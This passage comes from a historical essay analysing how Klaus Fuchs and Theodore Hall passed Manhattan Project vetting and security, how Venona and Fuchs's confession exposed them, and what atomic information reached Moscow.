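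The arrangement hid the doubts about Fuchs for years. McMahon said in February 1950 that he assumed the British had been unaware of Fuchs's political background. Within a month *Sharing of U.S. Atomic Data*, a press report from London, carried a *Daily Express* claim that America would refuse to share atomic secrets unless Britain reorganised its security. Brown concludes that Fuchs's exposure ended the small remaining prospect of a joint programme. If Garrett kept quiet to protect co-operation, his silence preserved it for six years but did serious harm.

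### The arithmetic of a copied check

The more one country's clearance relies on an ally's, the less protection it adds. An official who accepts the ally's clearance can still easily feel that two countries have approved the person.

Suppose each country's vetting misses 30 per cent of spies. Of 100 spies who apply, Britain catches 70. If the United States then makes its own inquiries and its mistakes are unrelated to Britain's, it catches 21 of the remaining 30, and 9 get through. If it accepts Britain's answer instead, all 30 get through.

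Most second checks fall somewhere in between. Let $m$ be the share of spies that each country misses, and let $d$ be the share of cases in which the second check simply repeats the result of the first. Then the share of spies who pass both is

$$m\,[\,d + (1-d)\,m\,].$$

| How often the second check repeats the first | Spies who pass both |
|---|---|
| Never | 9% |
| Half the time | 19.5% |
| Nine times in ten | 27.9% |
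| Always | 30% |

Even a serious American investigation of Fuchs would not have been fully independent of the British one. Neither country could reach witnesses in Germany, and both would have met the same quiet, hard-working man. If that made the two results agree automatically half the time, the American check would have cut the miss rate from 30 per cent to 19.5, half the gain from full independence. Fuchs's sister in Massachusetts mattered because she was a lead that did not depend on MI5's work.

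Treating a copied check as an independent one also makes officials underestimate the risk. Suppose one applicant in 100 is a spy, and each check catches 70% of spies and never rejects an innocent person. Someone who passes one check has about a 1 in 330 chance of being a spy. An official who believes the person passed two independent checks will put the chance at about 1 in 1,100. If the second check only copied the result of the first, the chance is still about 1 in 330, more than three times his estimate.

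Sharing responsibility between two countries can let more spies through than a single check would if each country relaxes because of the other. This may have happened in 1944. The MI5 officer who thought Fuchs "rather safer in America" was relying partly on the Americans to treat him roughly if they found him out, while they assumed MI5 would already have done so. If British officers expect a second check that never happens, and so miss 40 spies in 100 instead of 30, all 40 get through.

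### What a useful certificate would contain

In March 1950 the FBI suggested to the Attorney General that any foreign service clearing someone for American atomic work should send a documented report, and that the person should fill in a questionnaire for the FBI to use. Both ideas would have been practical in 1944. The questionnaire could have revealed Kristel Heineman's address. If Fuchs had left her out, anyone watching him would have discovered the omission when he visited her.

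The report mattered more. From what MI5 had in January 1944, it could have sent Groves a single page on Fuchs with these points:

- He was born in Germany and became a British subject in 1942.
- The German police named him as a communist in 1934. MI5 discounts this because of its source.
- An informant reported in 1941 that he was well known in communist circles.
- In July 1943 an MI5 officer warned that he might be passing on information. Others disagreed.
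- MI5 has found no political activity in Britain. It checked his mail for two weeks.
- Peierls, who vouches for him, also wants to keep him.
- MI5 cleared him in 1941 for research at Birmingham, five months after he had started.

Lansdale, who treated clear sympathy with the Communist Party as a security risk, is unlikely to have filed such a page without asking about it. He might still have let Fuchs in, but under surveillance or only for the work in New York.

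A clearance combines an estimate of the risk that someone will spy with a judgement about how much risk a particular job justifies, and someone told only that a scientist is "cleared" learns neither. If a scientist has a 3 per cent chance of being a spy, refusing him makes sense only where his spying could do at least 33 times as much harm as losing his work. The potential harm might have been below that threshold at Birmingham in 1941, but it was well above it at Los Alamos. The Americans needed Britain's estimate to judge the risk at Los Alamos, but they received only its decision about a different laboratory.

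Fuller certificates would have made MI5 worry about its informants, though it could have described what a source reported without identifying him. Writing the pages would have taken little time, because only nineteen British scientists went to Los Alamos and a limited number worked elsewhere. Ensuring honesty would have been harder, because the officials who would have written Fuchs's page wanted the Americans to accept him, and a summary can mislead by omission as easily as a single word can. Groves would have needed the right to put follow-up questions directly to MI5 instead of to the department supplying the scientist.

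A clearance also goes out of date. Fuchs's wartime clearance still gave him access in 1947, after his work, the alliance with Moscow and MI5's file on him had all changed. Hansard (1950) records that on 7 November an MP asked Attlee to consider screening people again, because ministers had just told the House that the main screening took place in 1943, "when circumstances were very different".

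## Theodore Hall: clearing a recruit with nothing against him

The US Army cleared Theodore Hall itself, without any foreign government vouching for him. As far as anyone knows, its officers had no adverse information about him.

Hall came to the project through John Van Vleck, a leading quantum theorist at Harvard. Oppenheimer had secretly recruited Van Vleck to help design the bomb, and Van Vleck recommended Hall, his star pupil, according to Harold Jackson's Guardian obituary of Hall, which Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall* reprints. A government interviewer told Hall only that the job was very secret and important to the war effort. Roy Glauber, a classmate whom the project also hired, learned no more. A stranger knocked on Glauber's dormitory door and asked whether he would take part in some unspecified scientific work, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's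 *Cambridge*, a page of oral histories.

Hall reached Los Alamos on 28 January 1944, according to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal* (2022). He had turned 18 three months earlier. Harvard awarded his degree in his absence that June, and the laboratory then put him in charge of a team working on the implosion trigger.

### What a longer check could have found

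Because Hall was a junior scientist born in New York, the Army probably gave him only its routine check, which consisted of a questionnaire and a search of files, and few 18-year-olds have a file. His older brother Edward had changed the family name from Holtzberg to get past employers who would not hire Jews, so a clerk who searched only under "Hall" would have missed anything on their parents.

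Sources disagree about how visible Hall's politics were. The Kirkus review of Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel's 1997 book *Bombshell* describes his left-wing leanings and Soviet sympathies as obvious and says he passed the security check without trouble. SPYSCAPE's *The Boy Who Betrayed America* says little was known of his political beliefs when he arrived. Both could be true, because his fellow students might have known a good deal that the Army never asked them about.

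An investigator who spent a few days at Harvard would have found left-wing associations to report. Hall belonged to the John Reed Society, which Smithsonian magazine calls Marxist and which was named after the American journalist who wrote an admiring account of the Russian Revolution. His roommate and closest friend, Saville Sax, was a communist whose mother worked for Russian War Relief, a charity often described as a communist front. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes’s Interview* (2017), the historian calls Hall "a young communist" but does not say whether Hall had joined a party organisation or only held communist opinions.

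Inquiries about the family would probably have helped Hall get clearance. According to Cathcart, Hall's brother Edward strongly influenced his radical ideas by bringing left-wing literature home. But Edward had also enlisted in 1939 and was repairing bombers in England, and an Army investigator could have learned about his service much more easily than about his reading.

Lansdale refused people who clearly sympathised with the Communist Party, so a thorough inquiry might have kept Hall out if somebody had persuaded Sax or another friend to talk. Refusing Hall would also have harmed the project very little, since in January 1944 he was an undergraduate and nobody at Los Alamos depended on him yet. On the illustrative figures used earlier for Fuchs, refusing a known communist makes sense if his spying would do at least 29 times as much harm as losing his work. That condition is easy to meet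 for a beginner at a bomb laboratory.

But the officer would have been right about Hall only because a rule against communists happened to cover him, along with many harmless people. The rule would also have been hard to defend at the time, when the Soviet Union was doing most of the fighting against Hitler and it was not unusual for students to admire it.

### When Hall decided

Hall made up his mind after he reached Los Alamos, but the idea may have been older. Jackson writes that it apparently first came up when Hall mentioned the new job to Sax. The Nation places their talks at Harvard, before Hall knew what the job was, and says both friends worried that the United States was keeping some new weapon from its Soviet ally. Hall learned what the weapon was only when he got to New Mexico. By that summer the German army was in retreat, and he began to fear that the bomb's real target would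 be the Soviet Union. His widow, Joan, wrote in a memoir that he had decided by October.

That month he took leave to spend his nineteenth birthday with his family in New York, where he and Sax looked for a Soviet agent. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Theodore Hall*, Hall first tried the offices of the American Communist Party, but in other accounts he first tried Amtorg, the Soviet trading company. The Soviet officials the two friends approached suspected an FBI trap. Eventually both men reached Sergei Kurnakov, a journalist who also worked for Soviet intelligence. Hall bit his nails as they talked, and he handed over a report on Los Alamos with a list of the scientists there.

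This clumsy search is the best evidence that Hall had no earlier connection with Soviet intelligence. He had to find a contact himself, and the people he approached did not trust him, whereas a courier already had instructions for meeting Fuchs when he reached New York.

Sax's part in the decision is harder to judge. According to the Soviet cable that reported the meeting to Moscow in November 1944, Hall handed over his report "on the advice of his comrade". A Soviet officer may have chosen those words to make an unknown volunteer sound more reliable. If they were accurate, Hall's roommate was the most important person for an investigator to find in January, although Sax would hardly have told a stranger what he and Hall had been discussing.

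### Hall's reasons, and his critics

Hall explained himself publicly only in the last years of his life. In a 1997 statement, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Theodore Hall; Gave Secrets to Soviets* (1999), he said that during 1944 he was "worried about the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons" if a depression followed the war. According to his wife's memoir, he had seen economic collapse bring fascists to power in Europe, thought the same might happen in America, and did not want such a government to be the only one with the bomb. He told CNN in 1998 that the right thing was "to act to break the American monopoly".

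Hall seems to have thought little about being caught. In a clip broadcast by WEMU (2023), a radio station covering a documentary about him, an interviewer asks whether it had occurred to him that he was breaking the law and might be executed, and he answers, "No." In a 1997 memorandum he conceded there had been some danger but remembered expecting "very little risk to myself". Clarke of MI5 had counted America's rougher treatment of spies as a safeguard, but it could not have deterred Hall much if he barely considered the penalty.

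The historian Alex Wellerstein distrusts these late explanations. In *Why spy?* (2015), he points out that nearly everything known about Hall's motives comes from what Hall said decades later, and that the balance of power was an easier reason to give in 1997 than in 1944. He suspects that ego mattered as much as ideology, and that Hall was the kind of clever 19-year-old who thinks he understands the world better than everyone else. Hall partly agreed, describing his younger self as "immature, inexperienced and far too sure of myself", though he added that he was not ashamed of him.

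Ronald Radosh, a historian of the Rosenberg case, objects more pointedly in the Washington Examiner's *Redhanded* (2002). He contrasts Hall's later defence with what Hall told a Soviet agent in 1944, that no country except the Soviet Union "could be entrusted with such a terrible thing". If Hall believed that, he was taking a side, even though he later spoke of balance.

The agent was Kurnakov, and his report of the conversation, which Spartacus Educational prints at length, partly answers both critics. In it, Hall goes on to argue that since nobody can take the bomb away from the other countries, the Soviet Union should know about it, so that at the peace conference it "won't find itself in the position of a blackmailed power". So he was already worried about an American monopoly in 1944 and did not invent the worry in old age. But he also favoured the Soviet Union, as Radosh says. Kurnakov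 was writing for Moscow and had reason to make his recruit sound devoted, so the warmest phrases may be partly his own.

The report casts more doubt on Hall's 1997 claim that he had expected "a very limited contact", just enough to tell the Soviet Union that the project existed. According to Kurnakov, Hall himself proposed further meetings to report on the progress of the experiments, because he thought the principle of the bomb was already widely known and the practical work was what mattered. He went on to deliver more information, first through Sax and then through another courier, Lona Cohen, which is harder to defend than the single warning he remembered intending.

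### A choice that came after the clearance

| | Fuchs, August 1944 | Hall, January 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had cleared him | Britain, whose word the Army accepted | The US Army |
| Known adverse information on file | A German police report, an informant's statement and an MI5 officer's warning | None |
| What people who knew him could have added | That he had openly taken Moscow's side | That he belonged to a Marxist society and roomed with a communist |
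| Contact with Soviet intelligence on reaching Los Alamos | At least two years of it | None |

A better inquiry could in principle have caught Fuchs with a courier, but in January 1944 Hall had not yet done any spying. He had no Soviet contact until his leave that October, so the Army would have found none even if it had investigated him for the whole nine months in between.

If the Army had made Hall wait those nine months before letting him into Los Alamos, however, he would not have spied in October either, because he would not have known about the bomb. He decided to spy because of what his clearance let him learn there. An interviewer at Harvard could not have asked how he would feel about an American atomic monopoly without revealing the secret that the clearance protected. The interviewer might have asked more vaguely whether allies should share their weapons, but plenty of loyal people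 would have said yes in early 1944.

Worrying about a monopoly didn't mark anyone out as a spy either. Niels Bohr, an eminent physicist who advised Los Alamos, urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project. Joseph Rotblat, whom Groves had insisted on seeing in person, quit over the exclusion of the Soviet Union, according to The Nation. Hall shared their concern but went to the Russians. An officer who had asked all three for their opinions would have had no good way to predict which one would become a spy.

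Hall, like Greenglass, became a spy only after he arrived at Los Alamos. Greenglass agreed to help the Soviet Union when his wife travelled to New Mexico to recruit him, after the Army had posted him there. It is unclear when Seborer began. Of the three whose start can be roughly dated, only Fuchs was already a spy when he arrived, so a perfect test for existing spies, given to everyone on arrival, would have stopped only one of them.

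For the other two, an officer had to either predict future conduct from a person's politics, which is much weaker evidence, or ask again later. The Army had a natural occasion to ask again about Hall when it drafted him. He had told Kurnakov that the Army was about to draft him but would certainly keep him in the same job, in uniform and on lower pay, and he was right. By then he had met a Soviet agent and, according to The Nation, had confided in Glauber in 1944. An officer who reviewed Hall's clearance at that point and talked to his old roommates could have learned something, though Glauber might not have given his friend away.

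### The cable, the FBI and the missing witness

The Army revoked Hall's clearance in June 1946, though it did not suspect him of espionage. Officers had come across a letter from Edward's English wife, who joked that she had heard he was working on something that went up with a big bang and asked him to send one over for Guy Fawkes Day. They also noticed that left-wing publications had been reaching him at Los Alamos for a year, apparently because overworked censors had missed them. The Army discharged him honourably, and he went to the University of Chicago for a doctorate. Evidence of his politics might have kept him out in 1944, but the Army acted on it only after the war, when he had already passed on what he knew.

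American codebreakers identified Hall from a Soviet cable of 12 November 1944. Soviet officers normally hid their sources behind code names, but this message was sent before Hall had one and spelled out his name. The translation in The Independent describes a furrier's son of 19 with "an exceptionally keen mind" who was "politically developed". An August 1950 summary by the codebreakers' agency (AFSA 1950) quotes the message, and the FBI had begun to investigate Hall that April, so Jackson's obituary is wrong to say that the codebreakers did not read it until 1961.

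FBI agents in Chicago questioned Hall and Sax separately for about three hours in March 1951, and both denied everything. Hall later described putting on his coat and walking to the lift, expecting handcuffs at every step. Robert McQueen, the agent who interrogated him, told the Washington Post in 1996 that he had been convinced of Hall's guilt but "could never develop enough evidence to prosecute him".

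The usual explanation for why Hall escaped prosecution is that the cable was the only evidence against him and the government would not reveal in court that it could read Soviet messages. Alan Belmont, a senior FBI official, also thought a judge would reject the cables as hearsay. The investigators had no witness to use instead. Harry Gold, whose confession led them to Greenglass, had never been Hall's courier and could not identify him. Gold's identification of Greenglass also drew suspicion away from Hall, since the FBI now had its second spy at Los Alamos.

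Dave Lindorff, who wrote the article in The Nation, finds this unconvincing. He obtained the FBI's file on Edward Hall, who by 1951 was an Air Force major designing engines for nuclear missiles. Lindorff argues that the Air Force needed Edward, that arresting his brother Theodore would have ruined him, and that the Air Force signalled this by promoting Edward soon after the FBI interviewed him in June. The historian Peter Kuznick, whom Lindorff quotes, notes that prosecutors convicted Julius Rosenberg without revealing the cables. Kuznick suggests that they could have pressured Theodore by charging his wife, or charged him with lying to the FBI.

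The dates count against Lindorff's theory. AFSA recorded in August 1950 that Hall and Sax "cannot be arrested yet", because nothing outside the messages showed what they had done. J. Edgar Hoover did not first write to the Air Force about Edward until January 1951. The comparison with Rosenberg is also weak, because Greenglass testified against him and nobody was willing to testify against Hall. Joan Hall met her husband after the war, so she could not have conspired with him at Los Alamos. To prove that Hall had lied to the FBI, prosecutors would have needed the same evidence they lacked for the spying. The Air Force's interest may still help explain why the FBI downgraded the case in February 1952. By then, Hall had been away from secret work for more than five years and was no longer in a position to leak anything.

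Lindorff is right that the secrecy was less useful than it seemed, because Moscow had already learned from its agents that the Americans were reading its cables. Soviet intelligence went on protecting Hall long afterwards. In the early 1990s, retired KGB officers published memoirs about a Los Alamos spy called "Perseus". *Project SOLO and Seborers*, an article on the CIA's website, identifies Perseus as an invention meant to keep attention off Hall.

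Hall moved to Cambridge in 1962 and became a respected biophysicist. British officers questioned him the following year when he applied to renew his work permit, and suggested that he ease his conscience by confessing. He declined, and they renewed the permit anyway. In 1966 FBI agents in Boston finally questioned Glauber, who told them he knew nothing about any spying. When the US government released the cables in 1995 and 1996, so many witnesses had died that a trial would have been very difficult.

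## Limiting and detecting what clearance missed

The Manhattan Project's security officers assumed that other governments would eventually get agents past clearance. They therefore tried to limit what each worker could learn and to watch for anyone who passed information on.

### Compartmentation, and the exception at Los Alamos

Compartmentation means giving each worker only the information the job requires. Groves called it "the very heart of security". Under the rules the National Counterintelligence Center quotes, managers were to divide employees into small teams that neither inspected nor discussed one another's work. The Army applied the same idea to industry by splitting up its plant blueprints, having suppliers make equipment in one place and assemble it in another, and giving workers at one Oak Ridge plant a plausible but false account of what they were producing.

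Written agreements governed what information could pass between sites. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, listed what Chicago and Los Alamos could exchange and who could exchange it. To discuss the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago.

Many scientists thought the policy slowed the work. Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that it had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because "the two two's were in a different compartment" and nobody put them together. His figure is a guess, and he was a determined opponent of the Army's methods. The physicist Edward Condon resigned from Los Alamos after about a month and blamed the policy. Groves believed the policy made people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs.

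Groves was probably right to compartmentalize the factories, where most workers carried out a process that others had designed. At Los Alamos, scientists were still designing the bomb. In an implosion bomb, the theorists' calculations, the shape of the explosive lenses, the timing of the detonators and the properties of plutonium all depended on one another, so a group that learned late of a change elsewhere could waste weeks. Oppenheimer therefore let his scientists talk freely across groups and held a regular colloquium for them. Groves put up with this arrangement, which in effect made the whole technical area one compartment.

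Fuchs learned a great deal from this openness. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division, told the FBI in 1950 that Fuchs knew as much restricted information as anyone and hardly needed to ask questions. Victor Weisskopf, another physicist in the division, thought that a few pages from Fuchs could have given Soviet scientists an intimate knowledge of how to build the bomb. He added that Fuchs could have helped them most by telling them which lines of research to ignore. Fuchs's own account, in the extract printed in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, fits this. He says that at first he mainly passed on his own work. At Los Alamos he gave away the principle of the plutonium bomb, which he called "the worst I have done".

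The openness also removed a warning sign. In a compartmentalized laboratory, a spy who wants information beyond his own work has to ask colleagues about theirs, and someone may remember the questions. Bethe could not recall Fuchs ever trying to get confidential information from a colleague.

Strict compartmentation would have reduced the damage but not prevented it, because Fuchs and Hall both worked on implosion. Each would still have known an important part of the design the Soviet Union most wanted, though neither could have described the whole bomb as well.

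### How the secrets left the laboratory

From late 1943 censors read the mail at Los Alamos, and security officers listened to telephone calls. Elsewhere in the project, surveillance squads followed suspects while posing as hotel clerks, electricians or gamblers. Oppenheimer, Compton, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley and the physicist Enrico Fermi had bodyguards almost continuously. The guards also worked as drivers, partly to hide their purpose. Compton's guard, a former Chicago policeman, travelled as his assistant.

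None of this stopped Fuchs, who owned a second-hand car. According to Perutz, he drove out of the compound and handed his papers to a Soviet agent in a deserted street in the nearest town. When he had no copy of a document, he wrote down the equations and data from memory before the meeting. Richard Feynman, a young physicist who knew Fuchs well, told the FBI that Fuchs could easily have gone to Santa Fe whenever he liked. Feynman himself went to Albuquerque almost every week to see his wife, so the limits on travel still left scientists able to meet a courier.

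Hall carried his first report to New York himself, on his birthday leave in October 1944, and couriers collected what he supplied later. Wellerstein explains that couriers mattered so much because security officers watched weapons scientists and the FBI watched Soviet officials, so a direct meeting would have been conspicuous. Harry Gold, the courier who met Fuchs, was a plain, hard-working man from Philadelphia whom nobody had reason to watch.

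### Why security at Los Alamos caught nobody

Groves's security force read mail and listened to calls but "caught not one spy at Los Alamos", according to Wellerstein. Investigators did not identify any of the four Los Alamos spies until 1949. The National Counterintelligence Center states that the project's agents learned of the spying there in the late summer of 1945, which seems too early. A Soviet defector exposed Nunn May that September, but Nunn May had worked in Montreal.

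The Army directed much of its effort at German spies. This is the usual explanation for its failure to detect the Soviet spies at Los Alamos, but it is incomplete, because the same force and the FBI broke up Soviet espionage at Berkeley and Chicago during the war. The scientists there had dealt with people whom investigators were already watching or soon found: Communist Party organisers, Soviet consular staff and, in Chicago, a Soviet agent with an engineering background. Investigators could trace these contacts to the laboratories. The party had no comparable organisation at Los Alamos, and investigators had no such lead through Gold.

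Security officers also tended to notice people who talked. Martin Deutsch, a physicist who often had Fuchs to his home, told the FBI about discussions at Los Alamos in 1944 and 1945 over whether the Soviet Union should know about the bomb. Some scientists held that if Washington would not tell the Russians, the scientists should. Deutsch recalled that almost everyone joined in, and that Fuchs was the only person he knew of who never did. An informer reporting what was said would therefore have named many loyal scientists but missed Fuchs.

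Fuchs was just as careful in private. He kept security rules because he was a spy, but his colleagues took this as a sign of loyalty. Feynman discussed politics and security with him almost nightly but could not remember any opinion Fuchs had expressed, and Fuchs never asked him to carry a letter or parcel to Albuquerque. Weisskopf noticed only that when Peierls criticised the Russians, Fuchs would say there was another side to it. Edward Corson, an American colleague, telegraphed Fuchs in jail to say he did not believe the charge. In his confession, Fuchs described dividing his mind into two compartments, one for friendship and one for spying, and called the result "a controlled schizophrenia".

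Leave was the most practical gap to close. Censors could read what Hall mailed from New Mexico, but no one seems to have checked whom he met in New York. Following everyone on leave would have taken many agents. If, for illustration, 500 key staff each took two weeks' leave a year and following one person for a day took six agents, the work would have come to 42,000 agent-days a year, or 140 agents each working 300 days. The project's detachment had 309 officers and agents at its peak. Following one trip in ten, chosen at random, would have taken 14 agents.

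A random check would most likely have missed Hall, who had a one in ten chance of being picked. But anyone following him that week would have seen a Los Alamos physicist walk into the offices of the Communist Party or the Soviet trading company. Haste does not fully explain why nobody tried random checks, because the project already had squads that followed people it suspected.

### Second chances after the war

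While Fuchs was still at Los Alamos, the FBI received evidence that he had been a communist. On 15 June 1945 its London representative forwarded two captured documents that the German security police had apparently prepared in the spring of 1941, before Germany invaded the Soviet Union. The FBI's later summary of the case describes a list of communists and Soviet agents that included Klaus Fuchs and his brother Gerhard. The list gave Klaus's date and place of birth and named the Gestapo office in Kiel.

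The entry in the Gestapo's list was better evidence than the report that the German consul had given the Bristol police in 1934. The Gestapo might have sent that report to harm a refugee, but it compiled the list for its own use. The Army had told the FBI the previous August that Fuchs was moving to Los Alamos, so the bureau had both pieces of information, but apparently nobody compared them. The entry described Fuchs as a student of philosophy, and the FBI had no instruction to check the British Mission, though a routine search of its files for nineteen names would have been a small job.

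The mathematician Israel Halperin's notebook, from the 1946 Canadian spy inquiry, was weak evidence by itself. Together with the German list, it would have shown that a man the Gestapo had recorded as a communist was also known to a suspect in an atomic spy case.

After Nunn May's conviction in May 1946, MI5 re-examined its records on atomic physicists who were foreign-born or thought to be on the far left. According to Coldspur's *Liverpool University*, it did not learn that Fuchs had returned to Britain until October, when Henry Arnold, the security officer at Harwell, wrote that Fuchs might be a communist. In November Michael Serpell argued that however valuable a refugee scientist's work was, "his possible danger to security" should be a prime issue. Joe Archer, who had given final approval to Fuchs's clearance in 1941, agreed with Serpell that Fuchs should be kept away from atomic work.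 Roger Hollis replied that Fuchs and Peierls were very unlikely to be spies, and two other senior officers, Dick White and Graham Mitchell, supported him.

MI5 settled the argument by putting Fuchs under surveillance for several months from January 1947. Kassimeris and Price explain that the surveillance found nothing because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. Officers could have allowed for this possibility, since Nunn May's arrest had been public for almost a year and gave any other atomic spy good reason to lie low.

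Suppose an officer had put the chance that Fuchs was a spy at 10 per cent. Suppose also that half of all spies would have suspended contact, that an active spy would have met his courier twice during the watch, and that the watchers had an even chance of noticing each meeting. They would miss an active spy one time in four, and a spy of either kind with probability

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.625.$$

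Finding nothing would then lower the chance that Fuchs was a spy from 10 per cent to about 6.5 per cent. That was a reason to watch him again later, but it hardly supported giving him a permanent post, as Harwell did in August 1948. Fuchs went back to spying and, by his own account, last handed over information in February or March 1949.

### What kept the clearance in place

The wartime need for speed had passed, but Britain still wanted Fuchs's knowledge, because few people in the country knew as much about how the Americans had built the bomb. As in the war, an officer who wanted him removed would have had to persuade the department he worked for, now the one that ran Harwell, to give him up.

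But Harwell did dismiss other people without proof of espionage. Kassimeris and Price report that Arnold's inquiries uncovered communist connections among several junior researchers, and that three had lost their jobs by May 1948. With Fuchs, MI5 looked for proof of espionage and left his clearance in place when it found none. Requiring proof is sensible for a prosecution but wrong for access to secrets, where a serious unresolved doubt can be enough to deny it. Removing a more valuable scientist seems to have required more evidence, though he could also do more harm.

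Earlier decisions probably influenced the officers too. Removing Fuchs in 1947 on the evidence MI5 already had would have meant admitting that the same evidence should have worried it in 1943, and the Americans would have asked why Britain had vouched for him. This is a guess, since no document quoted in these accounts gives it as a reason, but it would help explain why officers preferred to watch him quietly.

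MI5 also failed to question an obvious witness, Herbert Skinner, the deputy director of Harwell, who had known Fuchs at Bristol in the 1930s. In June 1950 Skinner complained to William Skardon, MI5's interrogator, that the service had let a known communist work on atomic energy. Skardon asked why Skinner had not reported it himself, since MI5's officers "were not psychic". Skinner accepted the rebuke, which was partly fair, but MI5 could have asked him first, just as it could have asked Born.

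Gossip about Fuchs may even have been ahead of the investigators. Deutsch told the FBI that at a party in Peierls's home around Christmas 1948, someone said that Fuchs had belonged to the German Communist Party and that British security was looking into it. Deutsch was speaking after the arrest and may have mistaken the year, but if he was right, guests were already discussing what Attlee later called a vague Nazi allegation.

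### From a decoded cable to Fuchs

Venona did what the reviews had failed to do because it began with the stolen material. Soviet clerks turned a message into numbers with a codebook, then hid the numbers by adding random digits from a pad, digit by digit and without carrying. Used once, such a pad is unbreakable. But the Soviet authorities had issued some pages twice. If two coded messages, $p_1$ and $p_2$, are hidden with the same digits $k$, the intercepted texts are $c_1 = p_1 + k$ and $c_2 = p_2 + k$. Subtracting one from the other removes the key:

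$$c_1 - c_2 = p_1 - p_2.$$

The codebreakers at Arlington Hall in Virginia then had to separate the two messages and reconstruct the codebook, so they usually recovered only fragments. Britain joined the work in 1948, according to The Independent.

One of these fragments, from a cable of 15 June 1944, reported that an agent with the cover name "Rest" had handed over a document whose serial number began "MSN-1", but the next digit was missing. Other information indicated that Rest had a married sister in the United States and might be a British scientist. In April 1949 the FBI showed British representatives the material on Rest, and they began trying to identify him.

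Working from the serial number, the FBI asked the Atomic Energy Commission what the MSN papers were. A liaison officer identified them, with some difficulty, as reports that British scientists had written in New York in early 1944. The FBI received the documents on 29 August 1949. MSN-12 was the third part of a study of fluctuations and efficiency in a diffusion plant, and its author was K. Fuchs. An official who knew the decoded text confirmed from the title that this was the paper in the cable.

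That did not yet prove that Fuchs was Rest, because someone else could have passed on a paper he had written. Peierls had worked in the same group and also had a sister in the United States. MI5 tapped both men's telephones and opened their mail. The FBI meanwhile searched its files on Fuchs and found the German list, Halperin's notebook and a married sister, Kristel Heineman. Coldspur adds that a visit to her helped point to Fuchs rather than Peierls. AFSA later summarised the evidence as a series of messages from June to November 1944. On 29 October 1949 the British told the FBI that the identification was "beyond all reasonable doubt".

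### Why the case needed a confession

Despite that certainty, the British could not use the cables in court against Fuchs, just as the cables could not be used later against Hall. The Scientist's *The Fuchs Case* notes that the prosecution never mentioned the codebreaking. Yet the Soviet agent Kim Philby, then Britain's intelligence representative in Washington, helped handle the case. He sent London a summary of the FBI's information on Fuchs, which is listed in The National Archives' catalogue entry for MI5's file, *Emil Julius Klaus FUCHS*.

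MI5 had nothing else against Fuchs. According to the same entry, its investigation "produced no evidence of his espionage". For the second time, MI5 was watching a spy who had stopped spying, as the taps and opened letters of late 1949 came months after Fuchs had last handed anything over.

Officials were therefore unsure whether they could ever charge Fuchs, and they feared that if they pressed him too hard he might flee to the Soviet Union with everything he knew. From the end of October Guy Liddell, the deputy head of MI5, wanted to move him to a job where he would see no secrets. In December Michael Perrin, who had handled Fuchs's wartime posting to America, suggested Liverpool University.

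Fuchs gave investigators an opening when he told Arnold, whom he regarded as a friend, that his father was taking up a post in East Germany. He raised it because it might make his position at Harwell impossible. Skardon questioned Fuchs on 21 and 30 December. Coldspur describes a partial confession at the first interview, but it cannot have amounted to much, since Liddell was still considering a university job for Fuchs afterwards.

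On 10 January 1950 John Cockcroft, the director of Harwell, told Fuchs that he would help him find a university post. Fuchs's biographer Nancy Thorndike Greenspan treats this as an inducement, in effect an offer to let him off if he co-operated. English courts could exclude a confession that someone in authority had obtained by a promise, so the prosecution might have lost its only evidence if Fuchs had withdrawn his confession and fought the case.

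Fuchs confessed fully to Skardon on 24 January. Three days later he dictated a statement at the War Office, corrected it and initialled every page. According to The New York Review of Books, he wanted to unburden himself of serious doubts about his spying and hoped, unrealistically, to rescue his position. He pleaded guilty on 1 March, and the trial lasted an hour and a half.

Fuchs's confession also helped to expose others. According to AFSA, Harry Gold was identified by combining details in the cables with what Fuchs and his sister told their questioners. Gold then led the FBI to Greenglass.

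## What the haste gained and what the spying cost

After Fuchs confessed, Michael Perrin, who had arranged for him to stay longer in America, questioned him about the technical information he had passed to Moscow. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy heard the confession and the record of this questioning read in closed session. Someone suggested publishing both so that the public would know how much he had given away. The argument against publication was that couriers might have garbled details that Soviet scientists could then correct from a newspaper. Fuchs might also have claimed to have passed secrets he had kept, hoping to see them printed. The committee's 1951 study therefore names the subjects he covered but leaves out most of the content.

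### What Moscow received

A country that wants an atomic bomb has to make the explosive material and design a weapon that uses it. Fuchs helped with both.

In New York he worked on the theory of gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force uranium gas through fine barriers repeatedly until it is much richer in uranium-235. The United States had built three plants for uranium-235, each using a different process, because nobody could tell in advance which would work best. Diffusion proved far superior, and the Joint Committee's staff reasoned that Soviet scientists who knew this could avoid expensive false starts. But they seem to have avoided few. David Holloway, a Stanford historian who interviewed leading Soviet bomb scientists, says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the Soviet project pursued every path, as the Americans had, and produced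 no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

Fuchs's information on plutonium was more useful. Some plutonium atoms split spontaneously, which would set off the chain reaction too early in a simple bomb that fires one piece of material into another. According to Holloway, this was totally new to the Soviet physicists, who had no plutonium to test. Implosion avoids the problem by crushing the plutonium very quickly. In June 1945 Fuchs described the implosion bomb in detail and included a sketch of its components and important dimensions, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's history of the Soviet project. The first Soviet bomb followed that design.

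Hall's deliveries are less well documented. Besides his first report and whatever he passed on about the implosion experiments, he listed eight of the project's sites, as a decoded cable of May 1945 shows. Wellerstein judges that Fuchs and the other spies together gave Moscow a reasonably complete understanding of how implosion was meant to work.

Fuchs kept supplying information after the war. Carnegie Quarterly credits him with telling Moscow how few bombs the United States had: nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty-six in 1948. He had left Los Alamos in June 1946, so he can hardly have supplied the later counts, though he could have given Moscow a basis for estimating them. In 1948 he also passed on ideas about the hydrogen bomb from a conference held at Los Alamos two years earlier. These did little harm, because the design did not work. Soviet officials showed the material to one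 group of physicists and kept it from another, which included Andrei Sakharov, who came up with the successful idea.

### Why a second source mattered

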